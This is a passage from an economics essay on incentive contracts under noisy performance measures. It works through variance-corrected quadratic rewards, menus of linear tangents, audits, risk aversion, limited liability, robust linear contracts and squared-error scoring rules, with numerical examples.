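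Understating the variance reduces the regulator's gain even more in this example. If the regulator assumes 0.16 when the variance is 0.36, it underpays every firm by 0.1, and types below about 0.10 refuse. Even the least productive firm was worth 3 to the regulator, so losing a tenth of the firms outweighs the 0.1 saved on each of the others, and the average gain falls to about 2.95. If it assumes 0.36 when the variance is 0.16, it overpays every firm by 0.1 and still gains about 3.07. A regulator unsure of the variance should therefore err on the high side here. It should also choose the smallest k that works, because the effect of any mistake is proportional to k. In the near-uniform standard with k = 9, a mistake of 0.2 in the variance would change every firm's average pay by 0.9.

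If k differs between the options, a wrong variance also distorts the choice among them. A regulator might vary k, for example, to bend the reward only where T bends downward. In the running example, suppose k equals the reported type θ̂. This menu works if the variance is right, since k is never below −1/2. But if the regulator overstates the variance by 0.2, the option for θ̂ pays 0.1θ̂ too much, and each firm gains by reporting a higher type than its own. The firm with θ = 0.6 reports about 0.67 and delivers about 1.30 instead of the 1.20 the regulator wanted.

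A regulator does not need to know the variance if it can obtain two independent readings of the same performance. Suppose two auditors separately examine the firm's costs and report savings of y₁ and y₂, each with an unbiased error. If the errors are independent, the product y₁y₂ averages x², whatever their variances. The regulator can then replace the square in the schedule with this product and pay 2y₁ − y₁y₂/2 − 1, which averages T(x) without correction. But if both auditors rely on the same misdated invoice, their errors are correlated. The product then averages x² plus the covariance of the errors, so the regulator must know the covariance instead.

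### When the firm can change the variance

So far we have assumed that the variance of the accounts is fixed. A firm may be able to change it, for instance by hiring better bookkeepers or by allocating shared expenses at the last minute. The errors can still average zero in either case, so this does not violate the assumption of unbiased noise, but it gives the firm a second way to raise its income.

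The regulator fixes the correction in advance, but the payment depends on the errors that occur. A reward that bends downward therefore pays the firm an average of k/2 for each unit by which it reduces the variance. In the repaired contract, with k = 1 and a correction based on a variance of 0.16, a firm that removes all the errors gains 0.08 on average, so it will remove them if doing so costs less than that. Its effort on savings stays the same, provided that better bookkeeping does not make saving harder.

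Some principals would welcome this. *Reduction of outcome variance* analyses a model in which the agent can exert both productive effort and effort that makes the outcome less variable. Lower variance helps the principal there because it makes the outcome a better guide to productive effort. But if the principal cannot observe the agent's effort to reduce variance, it has a second incentive problem. A downward-bending reward encourages that effort, although the regulator in the present example chose k for another purpose, and k/2 may be more or less than the extra accuracy is worth.

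A reward that bends upward instead gives the firm a reason to add noise. Under (y² − σ²)/4, each unit of added variance raises the firm's average pay by 1/4. Suppose the regulator has correctly estimated the variance at 0.36, and the firm then adds unbiased errors that raise it to 1.36. The firm gains 0.25 on average, half of the largest rent in the original contract. Even the firm with θ = 0, which was supposed to exert no effort and earn nothing, would make a profit of 0.25. If adding errors is free, the schedule puts no limit on how much variance a firm will add.

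A linear reward gives the firm no reason to do either, because the variance does not affect its average payment. This is a second advantage of linear rewards for a regulator that suspects firms can influence the accuracy of their accounts.

The variance may also change with performance without the firm intending it, for example if large savings are harder to measure than small ones. The expected payment for an extra unit of performance then differs from the intended payment by −k/2 times the rate at which the variance rises with x. If the variance grows with performance, a downward-bending reward weakens the incentive to save and an upward-bending one strengthens it.

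Suppose the typical error is a fifth of the true saving, so the variance is 0.04x². The recorded figure y still averages x, but its square averages 1.04x². In the running example, a regulator that pays y²/4 minus a constant therefore gives the firm a marginal payment of 0.52x instead of the intended 0.5x. The firm with θ = 0.6 then delivers 1.25 rather than 1.20, and changing the constant cannot correct this. The regulator can restore the intended contract by paying y²/4.16, which averages x²/4, but only if it knows how the variance changes with performance.

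## What can be implemented when more of the noise distribution is known?

A regulator that knows the variance can post a quadratic schedule that averages exactly what it wants to pay. The same idea extends to other shapes. Given the distribution of the errors, the regulator can look for a schedule R(y) that satisfies

average of R(x + ε) = T(x)

at every level of true performance x. A risk-neutral firm that faces R then behaves as it would under T with exact accounts. Every contract that works with exact accounts corresponds to some T, so a regulator that could always solve this equation would lose nothing to noise and would never need a menu.

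### Cubes and higher powers

Suppose T contains the term x³. The cube of the recorded figure is x³ + 3x²ε + 3xε² + ε³, which averages x³ + 3σ²x + μ₃. Here μ₃ is the third moment, the average of ε³, which is zero if the errors are symmetric. The regulator therefore replaces x³ with

y³ − 3σ²y − μ₃.

The lopsided errors used earlier have a 25 per cent chance of being +0.9 and a 75 per cent chance of being −0.3. Their variance is 0.27 and their third moment is 0.162. At x = 1, the expression equals 5.158 when the error is +0.9 and −0.386 when it is −0.3. Its average is 1, as it should be.

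Higher powers work the same way. The average of yⁿ is xⁿ plus lower powers of x, each multiplied by a moment of the errors, and the regulator can subtract these extra terms one after another. To implement a polynomial of degree n, the regulator therefore needs to know the first n moments, which are the averages of ε, ε² and so on up to εⁿ. A mistake about a lower moment changes what the firm earns from an extra unit of performance, but the nth moment appears only in the constant, so a mistake about it changes only the total the firm receives.

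For example, let T(x) be x − x³/12 minus a constant. The firm with θ = 0.5 should then deliver 1.16. When the accounts are noisy, the regulator posts (1 + σ²/4)y − y³/12, plus a constant. If the regulator overstates the variance by 0.2, the marginal reward is 0.05 too high everywhere and the firm delivers 1.19.

A menu of quadratic rewards would produce the same behaviour with less information. Intended performance runs from 0.83 to 1.46, and a curvature of k = 0.75 is sharp enough over that range. With this k, overstating the variance by 0.2 would add 0.075 to every firm's average pay and leave effort unchanged. So if T is smooth, the regulator needs the higher moments only when it wants to post a single schedule. The higher moments are also harder to estimate, because they depend more on rare, large errors. An error of 3 counts as 9 in the average of ε² but as 81 in the average of ε⁴.

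### Corners, jumps and ripples

Quadratic menus cannot exactly implement a uniform standard, such as x = 1 for every firm, because the noise-free schedule has a sharp peak. Whether knowing the full noise distribution helps depends on the distribution's shape.

Suppose the accounts are always wrong by exactly 0.3, and equally likely to be too high or too low. The regulator pays 1/2 if the recorded saving is 0.7 or 1.3, charges 1/2 if it is 0.1 or 1.9, and otherwise pays nothing. A firm that delivers 1 always receives 1/2. A firm that delivers 0.4 has a recorded saving of 0.1 or 0.7, so its average payment is zero, and the same is true of a firm that delivers 1.6. No other performance earns a positive average payment. Every firm therefore delivers 1, just as it would with exact accounts. But the schedule depends on the exact size of the errors, and if they are 0.31 instead of 0.3, a firm that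 delivers 1 receives nothing.

If the errors are normal, no schedule R can reproduce, on average, a T that has a jump or a corner. A small change in x changes the probability of each recorded figure only slightly, so the average payment is a smooth function of x even if R itself jumps. For example, if R pays a bonus of 1 for any recorded saving above 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average bonus rises gradually from 0.16 at x = 0.7 to 0.84 at x = 1.3.

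A menu does not solve the problem for the uniform standard. Every option would have to pay the same on average at x = 1, or all firms would take the most generous one. But the marginal cost of reaching 1 differs between firms, because a firm of type θ needs effort 1 − θ. Each option's average payment has a single slope at x = 1, which can match the marginal cost of only one type. Any other type could take that option, deliver slightly more or less than 1, and earn more than the regulator intended.

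The regulator can still approximate any continuous T as closely as it likes over a bounded range of performance. It chooses a polynomial close to T, then uses the moments of the errors to calculate the schedule to post. However, reproducing fine detail in T requires extreme payments.

Suppose T contains a ripple, sin(3x), and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the errors shrinks a ripple of frequency ω by a factor of e^(−ω²σ²/2), which is about 0.011 here. The posted schedule must therefore contain 90 sin(3y), so the firm's pay can swing by 90 in either direction to produce an average ripple of 1. At frequency 4, the required swing is almost 3,000. Such schedules are also very sensitive to mistakes about the standard deviation. At frequency 3, the average ripple is 2.35 times its intended size if the standard deviation is really 0.9, and only 0.39 times that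 size if it is 1.1.

### When one schedule does as well as a menu

In *Value of Communication in Agencies*, Melumad and Reichelstein (1989) asked whether a principal gains by offering a menu of contracts to an agent that already has private information. They found that under certain conditions, requiring each type of agent to prefer its own contract is so restrictive that a single contract based on the observed outcome does equally well. In other cases, a menu lets the principal create more efficient incentives.

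The regulator's problem contains examples of both. When the regulator wanted effort to fall with productivity but could use only straight lines, its best choice was to offer every firm the same line, so a menu had no value.

When the errors are normal, however, no single schedule can reproduce the outcome of the menu with two options, no reward or (2/3)y − 4/9. Under that menu, firms with θ below 1/3 choose no reward and exert no effort. A single schedule would have to pay zero on average at every x from 0 to 1/3. But with normal errors, an average payment that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere, so the more productive firms would have no reason to work either. The menu achieves the outcome exactly, and the regulator need only know that the errors average zero.

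Whether noise is harmless also depends on what the firm knows. According to Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, Picard; Melumad and Reichelstein; and Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey all found conditions under which noise costs the principal nothing. These papers assume that the agent's private information concerns only its cost of effort. The running example satisfies this assumption because θ affects only the effort needed to deliver a given x. Gottlieb and Moreira also let the agent know more than the principal about the distribution of outcomes, and the principal then loses from being unable to observe effort. In the regulator's case, some firms might keep tidier accounts than others without the regulator knowing which, so it would have no single variance to use in its correction.

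### Audits and very large fines

A regulator can also use a noisy measure to check what a firm has reported. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, studied the audits mentioned earlier, in which a firm that reported a high cost is penalised if its recorded cost is low, and must pay a refund to consumers. The regulator sets the firm's price before any audit, and in one important case the possibility of an audit does not affect that price.

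The firm in this model cannot change its costs. Caillaud and colleagues point out in their 1987 survey that if audits were free, the regulator could get the full-information result by refunding whatever cost the audit recorded. If the audit errors average zero, the firm breaks even on average whatever it reports, so it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A firm that could cut its costs would have no reason to do so under this scheme.

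When audits are expensive and fines are capped, the regulator must know more about the errors. It audits every firm whose reported productivity is below some threshold and charges the maximum fine if the recorded cost is below a cut-off. According to the survey, this cut-off is the most likely recorded cost for a firm of the reported type. If the errors are symmetric and cluster around zero, the cut-off equals the reported cost. An honest firm then pays the fine in half of its audits, so the regulator has to compensate it in advance.

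If fines are unlimited, the regulator hardly needs to audit. The survey shows this by adding random audits to the scheme described earlier, which gives a bonus B inside a band around the reported cost and a penalty N outside it. The survey compares the reasoning to a classic argument by the economist James Mirrlees.

Suppose half of all errors fall inside the band. The regulator sets the reward B equal to the fine N, so an honest firm breaks even on average. If a false report lowers the chance of landing in the band to 45 per cent, the firm loses an average of 0.1N per audit. With N = 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of an audit, the lie costs the firm 10 on average. With N = 1,000,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance, it costs 100. By raising the fine and auditing less often, the regulator can deter ever smaller lies while spending almost nothing on audits. The firm can then earn almost no rent from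 its private information.

This scheme doesn't require knowing the full distribution, but the information it does use must be accurate. As before, the errors must be symmetric and cluster around zero, and the regulator must know what share of them falls inside the band. If the true share is 49 per cent instead of 50, an honest firm loses 2 on average in the first case above and 20 in the second. The scheme also fails if firms cannot pay such fines.

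In the running example, the firm can change what the audit measures, so large fines cannot bring the regulator close to its full-information gain of 1. A productive firm that claims to be type 0 can deliver the same x as an honest type 0 with less effort. Their accounts look exactly alike, so no fine based on them can punish only the firm that lied. Fines can hold a firm close to the performance it announced, which at best brings the regulator near its noise-free gain of 2/3.

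To do better, the regulator needs a signal that depends on the firm's type but not on its effort, such as the costs of a similar firm elsewhere. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) summarises work on such signals by Crémer and McLean and by Riordan and Sappington. If the agent can bear unlimited losses and the signal's probabilities meet certain conditions, the principal can obtain efficient behaviour and leave the agent no rent.

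For instance, suppose the only types are 0 and 0.6, and the other firm's costs are high with probability 0.6 if the regulated firm is type 0 and 0.4 if it is type 0.6, the productive type. Under full-information terms, the productive firm would gain 0.42 by claiming to be type 0. So the regulator gives any firm that makes this claim a bonus of 0.84 if the other firm's costs are high and a fine of 1.26 if they are not. An honest type 0 breaks even on average. The productive firm would lose 0.42 on average, which cancels its gain from lying. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the bonus would have to be 10.29 and the fine 10.71. A weak signal therefore requires large bonuses and fines, and the regulator must know the signal's probabilities for each type.

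The table compares these schemes for a risk-neutral firm that can pay any fine.

| Schedule | Knowledge of the noise required | Behaviours it can implement |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of straight lines | The errors average zero | Patterns with a convex noise-free schedule |
| Menu of quadratic rewards | Zero average and the variance | Any feasible pattern with a smooth noise-free schedule |
| Single polynomial of degree n | The first n moments | Patterns whose noise-free schedule is a polynomial of degree n |
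| Single schedule of any shape | The whole distribution | Under some discrete errors, even a uniform standard; under normal errors, very smooth schedules exactly and other continuous ones approximately |
| Bonus inside a band, large fine outside | The share of errors inside the band, plus symmetry and clustering around zero | Close to any feasible pattern; close to full information if the firm cannot change what the audit measures |
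| Bonus and fine tied to an outside signal | The signal's probabilities for each type | Full-information behaviour without rents, if the probabilities meet certain conditions |

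## What changes if the agent dislikes risk, cannot be fined, or sees the noise first?

The earlier results assume that the firm cares only about its average payment, can pay any fine it incurs, and chooses its effort before it learns the error in its accounts. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes which schedules work and what the regulator must know.

### A firm that dislikes risk

Suppose the firm has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that it is equally averse to a given gamble however rich it is, and let r measure the strength of this aversion. Such a firm values a normally distributed income at its average minus r/2 times its variance. If the errors in the accounts are normal, the reward g + sy is also normal, with variance s²σ². The risk therefore reduces the reward's value to the firm by rs²σ²/2, in addition to the firm's effort cost of e²/2.

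Suppose first that the regulator knows the firm's type, so it pays no information rent. The risk does not depend on effort, so the firm still exerts effort s. The regulator has to compensate it for both the effort and the risk, and gains

θ + s − s²/2 − rσ²s²/2.

The regulator's gain is largest when the slope is s = 1/(1 + rσ²). With r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best slope is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the gain. A risk-neutral firm would get a slope of 1 and add 0.5. If the regulator offered the risk-averse firm a slope of 1, the incentive would add nothing, because the extra performance is worth 1, the effort costs 0.5 and the risk costs another 0.5. So the regulator now needs to know both r and the variance even to choose a linear schedule.

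The menu of tangents also no longer produces the intended behaviour when types are private. A firm of type θ now values the option θ̂y − θ̂² at θθ̂ − (1 + rσ²)θ̂²/2, which is largest at θ̂ = θ/(1 + rσ²). With the same numbers, the firm with θ = 0.6 chooses the line for 0.3 and exerts half the intended effort. The regulator could restore the original choices by adding rσ²θ̂²/2 to each option, but the menu would then depend on the variance and would no longer achieve universal implementation.

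In this example the regulator should not restore them. Doing so would reduce its average gain from 0.583 under the original menu to 0.5, which it could get with no reward at all. Once the regulator counts the cost of risk, it wants an effort of θ/(1 + rσ²), which is what the firms choose from the original menu. This match depends on the uniform distribution of types. With most other distributions, the best menu of lines changes with r and σ².

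Quadratic rewards expose the firm to more risk. With normal errors, the variance of the payment at the target is s²σ² for a linear option and s²σ² + k²σ⁴/2 for a quadratic one. In the near-uniform standard, where k = 9, k²σ⁴/2 is about 10 if σ² = 0.5, while s²σ² is below 0.5.

The problem is worse than these figures suggest, because a downward-bending parabola has no lower limit. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the firm's expected loss of utility includes the average of exp(rkε²/2), leaving aside a term in the slope. Since the normal density falls at the rate exp(−ε²/(2σ²)), this average is infinite if rkσ² is 1 or more, and the firm will then reject the contract whatever the fixed payment. With r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, this happens at k = 1, the curvature used to repair the counterexample.

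### When linear pay is best for a risk-averse agent

A regulator that is not restricted to linear schedules can sometimes avoid the cost of risk. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2016) lists three cases in which the principal loses nothing by not observing effort: there is no uncertainty, the agent is risk-neutral, or the range of possible outcomes shifts with effort. To illustrate the third, suppose θ = 0 and the errors are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A firm that exerts effort 1 always records at least 0.5. The regulator can pay it a fixed 1/2 for any record of 0.5 or more and impose a heavy fine below that. The firm bears no risk if it complies, and it could incur the fine if it did any less.

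Normal errors have no such cut-off, but the slides for Holmstrom's lecture cite an example by Mirrlees in which punishing very rare failures very severely comes close to the same result.

In general, the best contract bases pay on how strongly each outcome indicates that the agent worked hard, so a lower record can earn more than a higher one. Suppose the errors cluster around −1 and +1, and the firm chooses between effort levels of 0 and 0.5. Its records then cluster around −1 and 1 if it makes no effort, and around −0.5 and 1.5 if it works. A record of −0.5 is better evidence of effort than a record of 1, so the best contract pays more for it.

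In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) explained why such schedules may fail in practice. In their model, the agent adjusts its effort as results come in. If a contract pays a bonus only when total savings pass some target, a firm that is comfortably ahead by October can reduce its effort. Under a linear contract, an extra unit of savings earns the same amount whatever the date or earlier results. With constant absolute risk aversion, earlier luck does not change the firm's attitude to risk either, so the principal has no reason to vary the slope.

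In the continuous-time version, the agent controls the average rate at which results accumulate, while small random fluctuations constantly disturb them. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best contract is the same as in a single-period problem with normal errors and pay restricted to be linear. For a firm of known type, this justifies the slope 1/(1 + rσ²) without assuming that the contract is linear.

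Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, checked whether the result depends on continuous time. They showed that as the periods in a discrete-time model get shorter, the best scheme approaches the linear one. According to the published version (2002), the approximation also holds when the principal sees only total profits at the end, provided the agent can destroy profits unnoticed. That condition stops the principal from paying less for a higher total, because the agent would discard the excess.

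The conditions are still demanding. Edmans and Gabaix (2011), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, list exponential utility (also called constant absolute risk aversion), an effort cost equivalent to a deduction from pay, normal noise and continuous time. They point out that people often become less averse to a given gamble as they grow richer, and that managers' contracts are often convex.

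### When the firm sees the error before it acts

Edmans and Gabaix replaced most of these conditions with an assumption about timing. In each period of their model, the agent observes the noise before choosing its effort. For example, a firm might learn in November, while it can still change its spending, that a misdated invoice has made its savings look 0.3 too high.

Suppose the firm picks its option, then sees ε, and then acts. On a linear option, effort stays at s whatever the error is. Under the schedule (y² − σ²)/4, an extra unit earns (x + ε)/2 and costs x − θ. Setting these equal gives x = 2θ + ε, so effort is

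e = θ + ε.

With errors of 0.3 either way, the firm with θ = 0.6 exerts an effort of 0.9 or 0.3. Its average effort is still 0.6, but the swings raise its average cost of effort from 0.18 to 0.225 and the regulator's average payment from 0.36 to 0.4275. The correction for the variance no longer works because it requires the error to be independent of performance, and the firm now makes its performance depend on the error.

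With a downward bend, the firm offsets the error instead. If the curvature is k, the firm changes its performance by −kε/(1 + k). Under the near-uniform standard, where k = 9, a firm whose accounts overstate savings by 0.3 delivers 0.27 less. Its recorded figure stays close to the target, so the regulator sees uniform results while true performance varies almost as much as the errors do.

If the principal wants the same effort whatever the error, the contract's slope must therefore equal the marginal cost of that effort at every figure the firm might record, so the contract must be a straight line over that range. This holds for any noise distribution. Risk aversion does not change the firm's effort, because no uncertainty remains when it acts, although the firm still faces risk when it signs the contract. Edmans and Gabaix obtain linear pay in this way when effort has a monetary cost. If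 the agent's utility instead multiplies pay by a term that depends on effort, the logarithm of pay is linear in performance.

The argument takes the desired effort as given. Edmans and Gabaix justify a constant target for agents such as chief executives, whose effort affects a firm's output so much that inducing the highest productive effort is worth its cost. A constant target fits less well for a regulator that wants different effort from different types and so needs a menu. If the firm sees the error before it picks from the menu of tangents, it chooses as if its type were θ + ε, as it did with a known bias.

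### When payments cannot fall below zero

Under limited liability, payments to the agent cannot fall below some floor, often zero. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) shows how this changes a contract with one high and one low payment. Without a floor, the low payment is generally a fine, and the agent is only just willing to accept the contract. With a floor of zero, the low payment is zero and the participation constraint no longer binds. The principal can then motivate the agent only by raising the high payment, which usually leaves the agent with a rent.

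The menu of tangents relies on negative payments. Suppose the accounts are equally likely to be 0.9 too high or 0.9 too low, and the regulator replaces every negative payment with zero. The firm with θ = 0.6 now gains by choosing the line meant for type 1, which pays y − 1. It exerts effort 0.5 and delivers 1.1. If the error is in its favour, it receives 1. If not, it receives nothing instead of owing 0.8. Its expected profit is 0.375 instead of the intended rent of 0.18, and the regulator gains 0.6 from it instead of 0.84. Raising every payment until none could be negative would remove the problem, but the regulator would need to know the largest possible error and would have to pay the increase to every firm.

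*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a principal pays an agent to run a costly experiment whose noisy result decides whether a product is launched. The principal cannot charge the agent for launches that turn out to be harmful, so giving the agent a share of the product's value does not deter wasteful experiments.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) pointed out in *Does improved information improve incentives?* that more accurate accounts can weaken incentives when payments have a floor. Suppose the regulator pays 1 for each unit of recorded savings above 1.5 and nothing below. If the errors are plus or minus 1.4, a firm with θ = 0 exerts an effort of 0.5, because a favourable error takes it past the threshold. If the errors are only plus or minus 0.5, reaching the threshold costs the firm more than it earns, so it exerts no effort.

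### A guarantee over every unbiased error

Carroll and Meng asked whether a principal that cares about profit would choose a reliable contract, one that induces the same effort for every error the agent might see before acting. Both parties are risk-neutral, and payments cannot be negative. The agent's cost of effort is known, so the error is the only hidden type. The principal knows that the error ε averages zero and never falls below some bound a, but does not know its distribution. It therefore judges each contract by the lowest average profit the contract could yield under any distribution that fits these facts, and chooses the contract for which this guaranteed profit is highest.

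For example, suppose that θ = 0, so performance equals effort, that the cost is still e²/2 over the relevant range, and that the lower bound is −0.2. Carroll and Meng treat ε as a shock to output rather than a measurement error, but average profit is the same either way because ε averages zero. Without noise, the principal would pay 0.5 for an effort of 1 and keep 0.5.

The lowest linear contract of slope s that never pays less than zero is s(y + 0.2). The agent exerts effort s and receives s² + 0.2s on average, so the principal keeps an average of 0.8s − s² under any distribution. The best slope is 0.4, which guarantees an average profit of 0.16.

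This contract pays more than it needs to at low outputs. An agent that exerts an effort of 0.4 never produces less than 0.2, so the payments below 0.2 only make shirking more attractive. Carroll and Meng's solution is to pay nothing at low outputs and follow a steeper line above them. In the example, the best contract pays

max(0.8y − 0.16, 0).

The agent exerts an effort of 0.8 whatever the error. In the worst case, ε = −0.2, output is 0.6 and the payment is 0.32, which just covers the cost of effort. The agent would do no better by shirking, because output would then be −0.2, which earns nothing. The average payment is 0.48, so the principal is guaranteed 0.32, twice as much as under the best linear contract. A linear contract with the same slope, 0.8(y + 0.2), would pay 0.32 more at every output that occurs and leave the principal with nothing.

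No contract can guarantee more than 0.32. Carroll and Meng prove this by finding the worst distribution for the principal, an exponential starting at the lower bound, in which small negative errors are common and large positive ones are rare. They treat the error as the agent's type. As in the regulator's original problem, asking for more effort at one error raises the rent at every larger error. The size of this effect again depends on a ratio, the share of errors above ε divided by the density at ε.

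In an exponential distribution the ratio is constant, and in the example it is 0.2. The principal therefore sets e + 0.2 equal to the benefit of 1 and wants an effort of 0.8 at every error. A principal who knew this distribution could earn at most 0.32. The piecewise-linear contract earns 0.32 under every distribution, so no contract can guarantee more.

This result depends on errors having a known lower bound but no known upper bound. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, the principal cannot guarantee any profit. If they also have a known upper bound, the principal can do better by asking for more effort when the error is larger, up to the efficient level at the largest error. But the improvement may be small. If errors never exceed 0.2 in either direction, Carroll and Meng's formulas give an effort that rises from about 0.72 to 1 and a guaranteed profit of 0.324, compared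 with 0.32 under constant effort. As the upper bound grows, the best contract approaches the one with constant effort.

Carroll and Meng's model never supports a fully linear contract, and it supports contracts with constant effort only under a particular combination of assumptions. They suggest that a more general case for such contracts would need a more complex model.

### Other kinds of uncertainty

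The answer changes again if the agent must act before it sees the noise. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) studies a principal that knows the average signal each level of effort produces, but not the signal's distribution. When neither payments nor signals can be negative, a linear contract gives this principal the best guarantee.

With a single task, the reason is simple. Suppose recorded savings lie between 0 and some maximum M. If every record is either 0 or M, with probabilities that give the right average, any contract pays the same on average as the straight line joining its payments at 0 and M. The line earns the principal the same profit under every other distribution, so the original contract's guarantee cannot exceed the line's. Removing any fixed payment from the line reduces what the principal pays. In the example with θ = 0, the best contract pays y/2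 and guarantees a profit of 0.25. Zuo extends the result to several tasks, where the proof is harder. The result does not require an unbiased signal, as long as the principal knows how the signal's average depends on effort and this relationship is well behaved.

Even a good guarantee can be far below what a better-informed principal would earn. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that a linear contract's worst-case shortfall from the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions the agent can take.

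The principal may also not know how the agent thinks output varies around its average. Rosenthal (2025), *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies this case when both parties know the average output for each effort level. In one example, low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20 and produce average outputs of 40, 80 and 120. If output cannot exceed 160, the best contract pays the agent everything above 80 and guarantees the principal 80. The best linear contract pays the agent three-eighths of output and guarantees the principal only 75.

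But if output can reach 250, the linear contract is best. An agent might believe that low effort yields 250 with probability 0.16 and nothing otherwise. Under the first contract, it would expect to earn 27.2 from low effort but might earn only 20 from high effort after costs. The more extreme the outcomes an agent can imagine, the riskier a contract that bends upward becomes.

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considered a principal who knows only a few of the actions available to the agent. Each action has a cost and produces some distribution of output. The principal judges a contract by its worst performance over all the other actions the agent might have. Payments cannot be negative, and both sides are risk-neutral.

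Suppose the principal knows of one action, which costs the agent 0.25 and produces 1 on average. If the contract pays half of output, the agent can earn 0.25 from this action after its cost. It will choose an unknown action only if that earns it at least as much, so its average payment is at least 0.25. The principal keeps as much as it pays, so it also gets at least 0.25. Carroll proved that no other contract gives a better guarantee. Any contract's guarantee depends on linking the principal's profit to the agent's pay, and a linear contract links them as tightly as possible.

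The menu of tangents works because a line averages out errors that the firm does not control. Carroll's contract has a different basis, which is that the agent profits only when the principal does, even if the agent chooses how random output is. But this holds only if the principal pays for output itself. If y were only a recorded figure, one of the unknown actions might be an easy way to inflate it, and the agent could then profit at the principal's expense.

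Carroll compared only contracts that the principal chooses with certainty. Kambhampati showed in 2023 that the principal can guarantee more by choosing at random between two linear contracts and showing the agent the result before it acts. In the example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the principal pays 30 or 50 per cent of output. The worst unknown action for the 50 per cent contract costs nothing and produces 0.5. The principal then keeps 0.25 under that contract and 0.35 under the 30 per cent contract, an average of 0.30. The worst unknown action for the 30 per cent contract produces only 1/6, but an agent offered 50 per cent would take the known action instead, so the principal's average is about 0.31. The coin toss therefore guarantees 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the best single contract.

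Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large. They also proved that the principal can do as well by drawing only from linear contracts. Offering menus does not improve the guarantee further. Rosenthal, by contrast, found broad conditions under which randomising does not help a principal who is uncertain about the agent's beliefs.

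The benefit of randomising in Carroll's setting also depends on timing. The coin toss helps if the agent's possible actions are already fixed when the principal draws the contract. It has no value if the worst case can depend on the contract drawn, for instance because the agent looks for new actions once it knows its share. Carroll's original result then applies.

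## Why can squared-error scoring be used without knowing the variance?

Clients pay forecasters by squared error, and statisticians fit models by minimising it, without knowing how noisy the outcomes are. They can do this because a forecaster only reports on the outcome and doesn't change it. The firm does change the outcome, so the regulator has to know the variance of the errors to set a quadratic reward at the right level.

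### What a forecaster can influence

Suppose an analyst has to forecast the saving y that a firm will record. It will be 0.9 with probability 0.6, 1.2 with probability 0.2, or 2.1 with probability 0.2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 0.216. The analyst reports a figure m and receives a fixed fee minus (y − m)². Expanding the square gives

−(y − m)² = 2my − m² − y².

The analyst cannot affect y², so the best report m depends only on the first two terms, 2my − m². These are linear in y, so their average is 2mμ − m², where μ is the mean of y. This average is largest at m = μ for any noise with a finite variance.

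The variance adds the same amount to every report's average loss, so it doesn't affect which report scores best. For a report m of an outcome with mean μ and variance σ², the average loss is (m − μ)² + σ². If μ is 1.2 and σ² is 0.216, the average loss is 0.216 for a report of 1.2 and 0.306 for a report of 0.9. Doubling the variance adds 0.216 to both, so 1.2 is still better by 0.09. Noise also adds equally to every candidate's average loss when a client compares two forecasters of the same outcomes, or when a developer fits a reward model to raters' scores by least squares.

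The level does matter if the analyst can turn down the job. With a fee of 0.3, an honest analyst expects to earn 0.084, but would expect to lose 0.132 if the variance were twice as high. The client can avoid this problem by leaving out y² and paying 2my − m². An honest report then earns μ² on average, whatever the variance. This version works even if the variance is infinite, which makes the average squared error infinite for every report.

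The argument requires y² to have the same coefficient whatever the analyst reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the squared relative error, (y − m)²/m², as an example where the coefficient varies. The best report is then the average of y² divided by the average of y, which equals μ + σ²/μ, or 1.38 in the example. The analyst overstates the forecast because dividing by a larger m² reduces the penalty, and the amount of overstatement depends on the variance. The regulator had the same problem when the curvature differed between its options.

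### Tangent menus as scores

In the running example, a firm that reports θ̂ receives θ̂y − θ̂². Its target is m = 2θ̂, so the payment is my/2 − m²/4, which equals

y²/4 − (y − m)²/4.

The menu of tangents is a squared-error score for the forecast m, plus a bonus of y²/4. The two y² terms cancel, so the regulator does not need to know the variance.

The same construction works with any convex function φ. Let the analyst's payment be

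φ(m) + φ′(m)(y − m).

As a function of y, this payment is the tangent line to φ at m, so the average payment is highest at m = μ, for the same reason that firms report truthfully under the regulator's menu. Choosing φ(m) = m² gives 2my − m², and choosing φ = T gives the regulator's menu.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that essentially every score that always makes the mean the best report has this form. Gneiting's version of the theorem assumes some smoothness and allows additional terms that depend only on y. Up to scale, squared error is the only one of these scores that depends solely on the forecast error y − m.

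Osband and Reichelstein (1985), in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*, extended Savage's approach to the averages of functions of y, such as y². A client can therefore learn the variance by asking for the averages of both y and y². Asking for the variance alone would not work. Gneiting reviews a theorem that if a score can elicit a property, and two distributions share the same value of it, any mixture of them must share that value too. The variance fails this condition, because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25.

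Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved a theorem that covers both scoring rules and contracts with a single agent. It applies when the agent's expected reward from each report is a straight-line function of what it privately knows. Telling the truth is then always a best choice if and only if these lines are tangents to a convex function. The analyst privately knows μ, and the firm privately knows θ. If the firm reports θ̂, it expects a profit of θθ̂ − θ̂²/2, which is the tangent at θ̂ to the rent curve θ²/2. The straight lines failed in the counterexample because the intended rent curve was concave.

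In *Convexity and incentive design*, Border applies the same reasoning to a buyer who privately knows what an object is worth. The buyer's expected gain must be a convex function of this value, and its slope is the probability of getting the object. A buyer with a higher value must therefore be at least as likely to get it.

### Why the regulator cannot always drop the square

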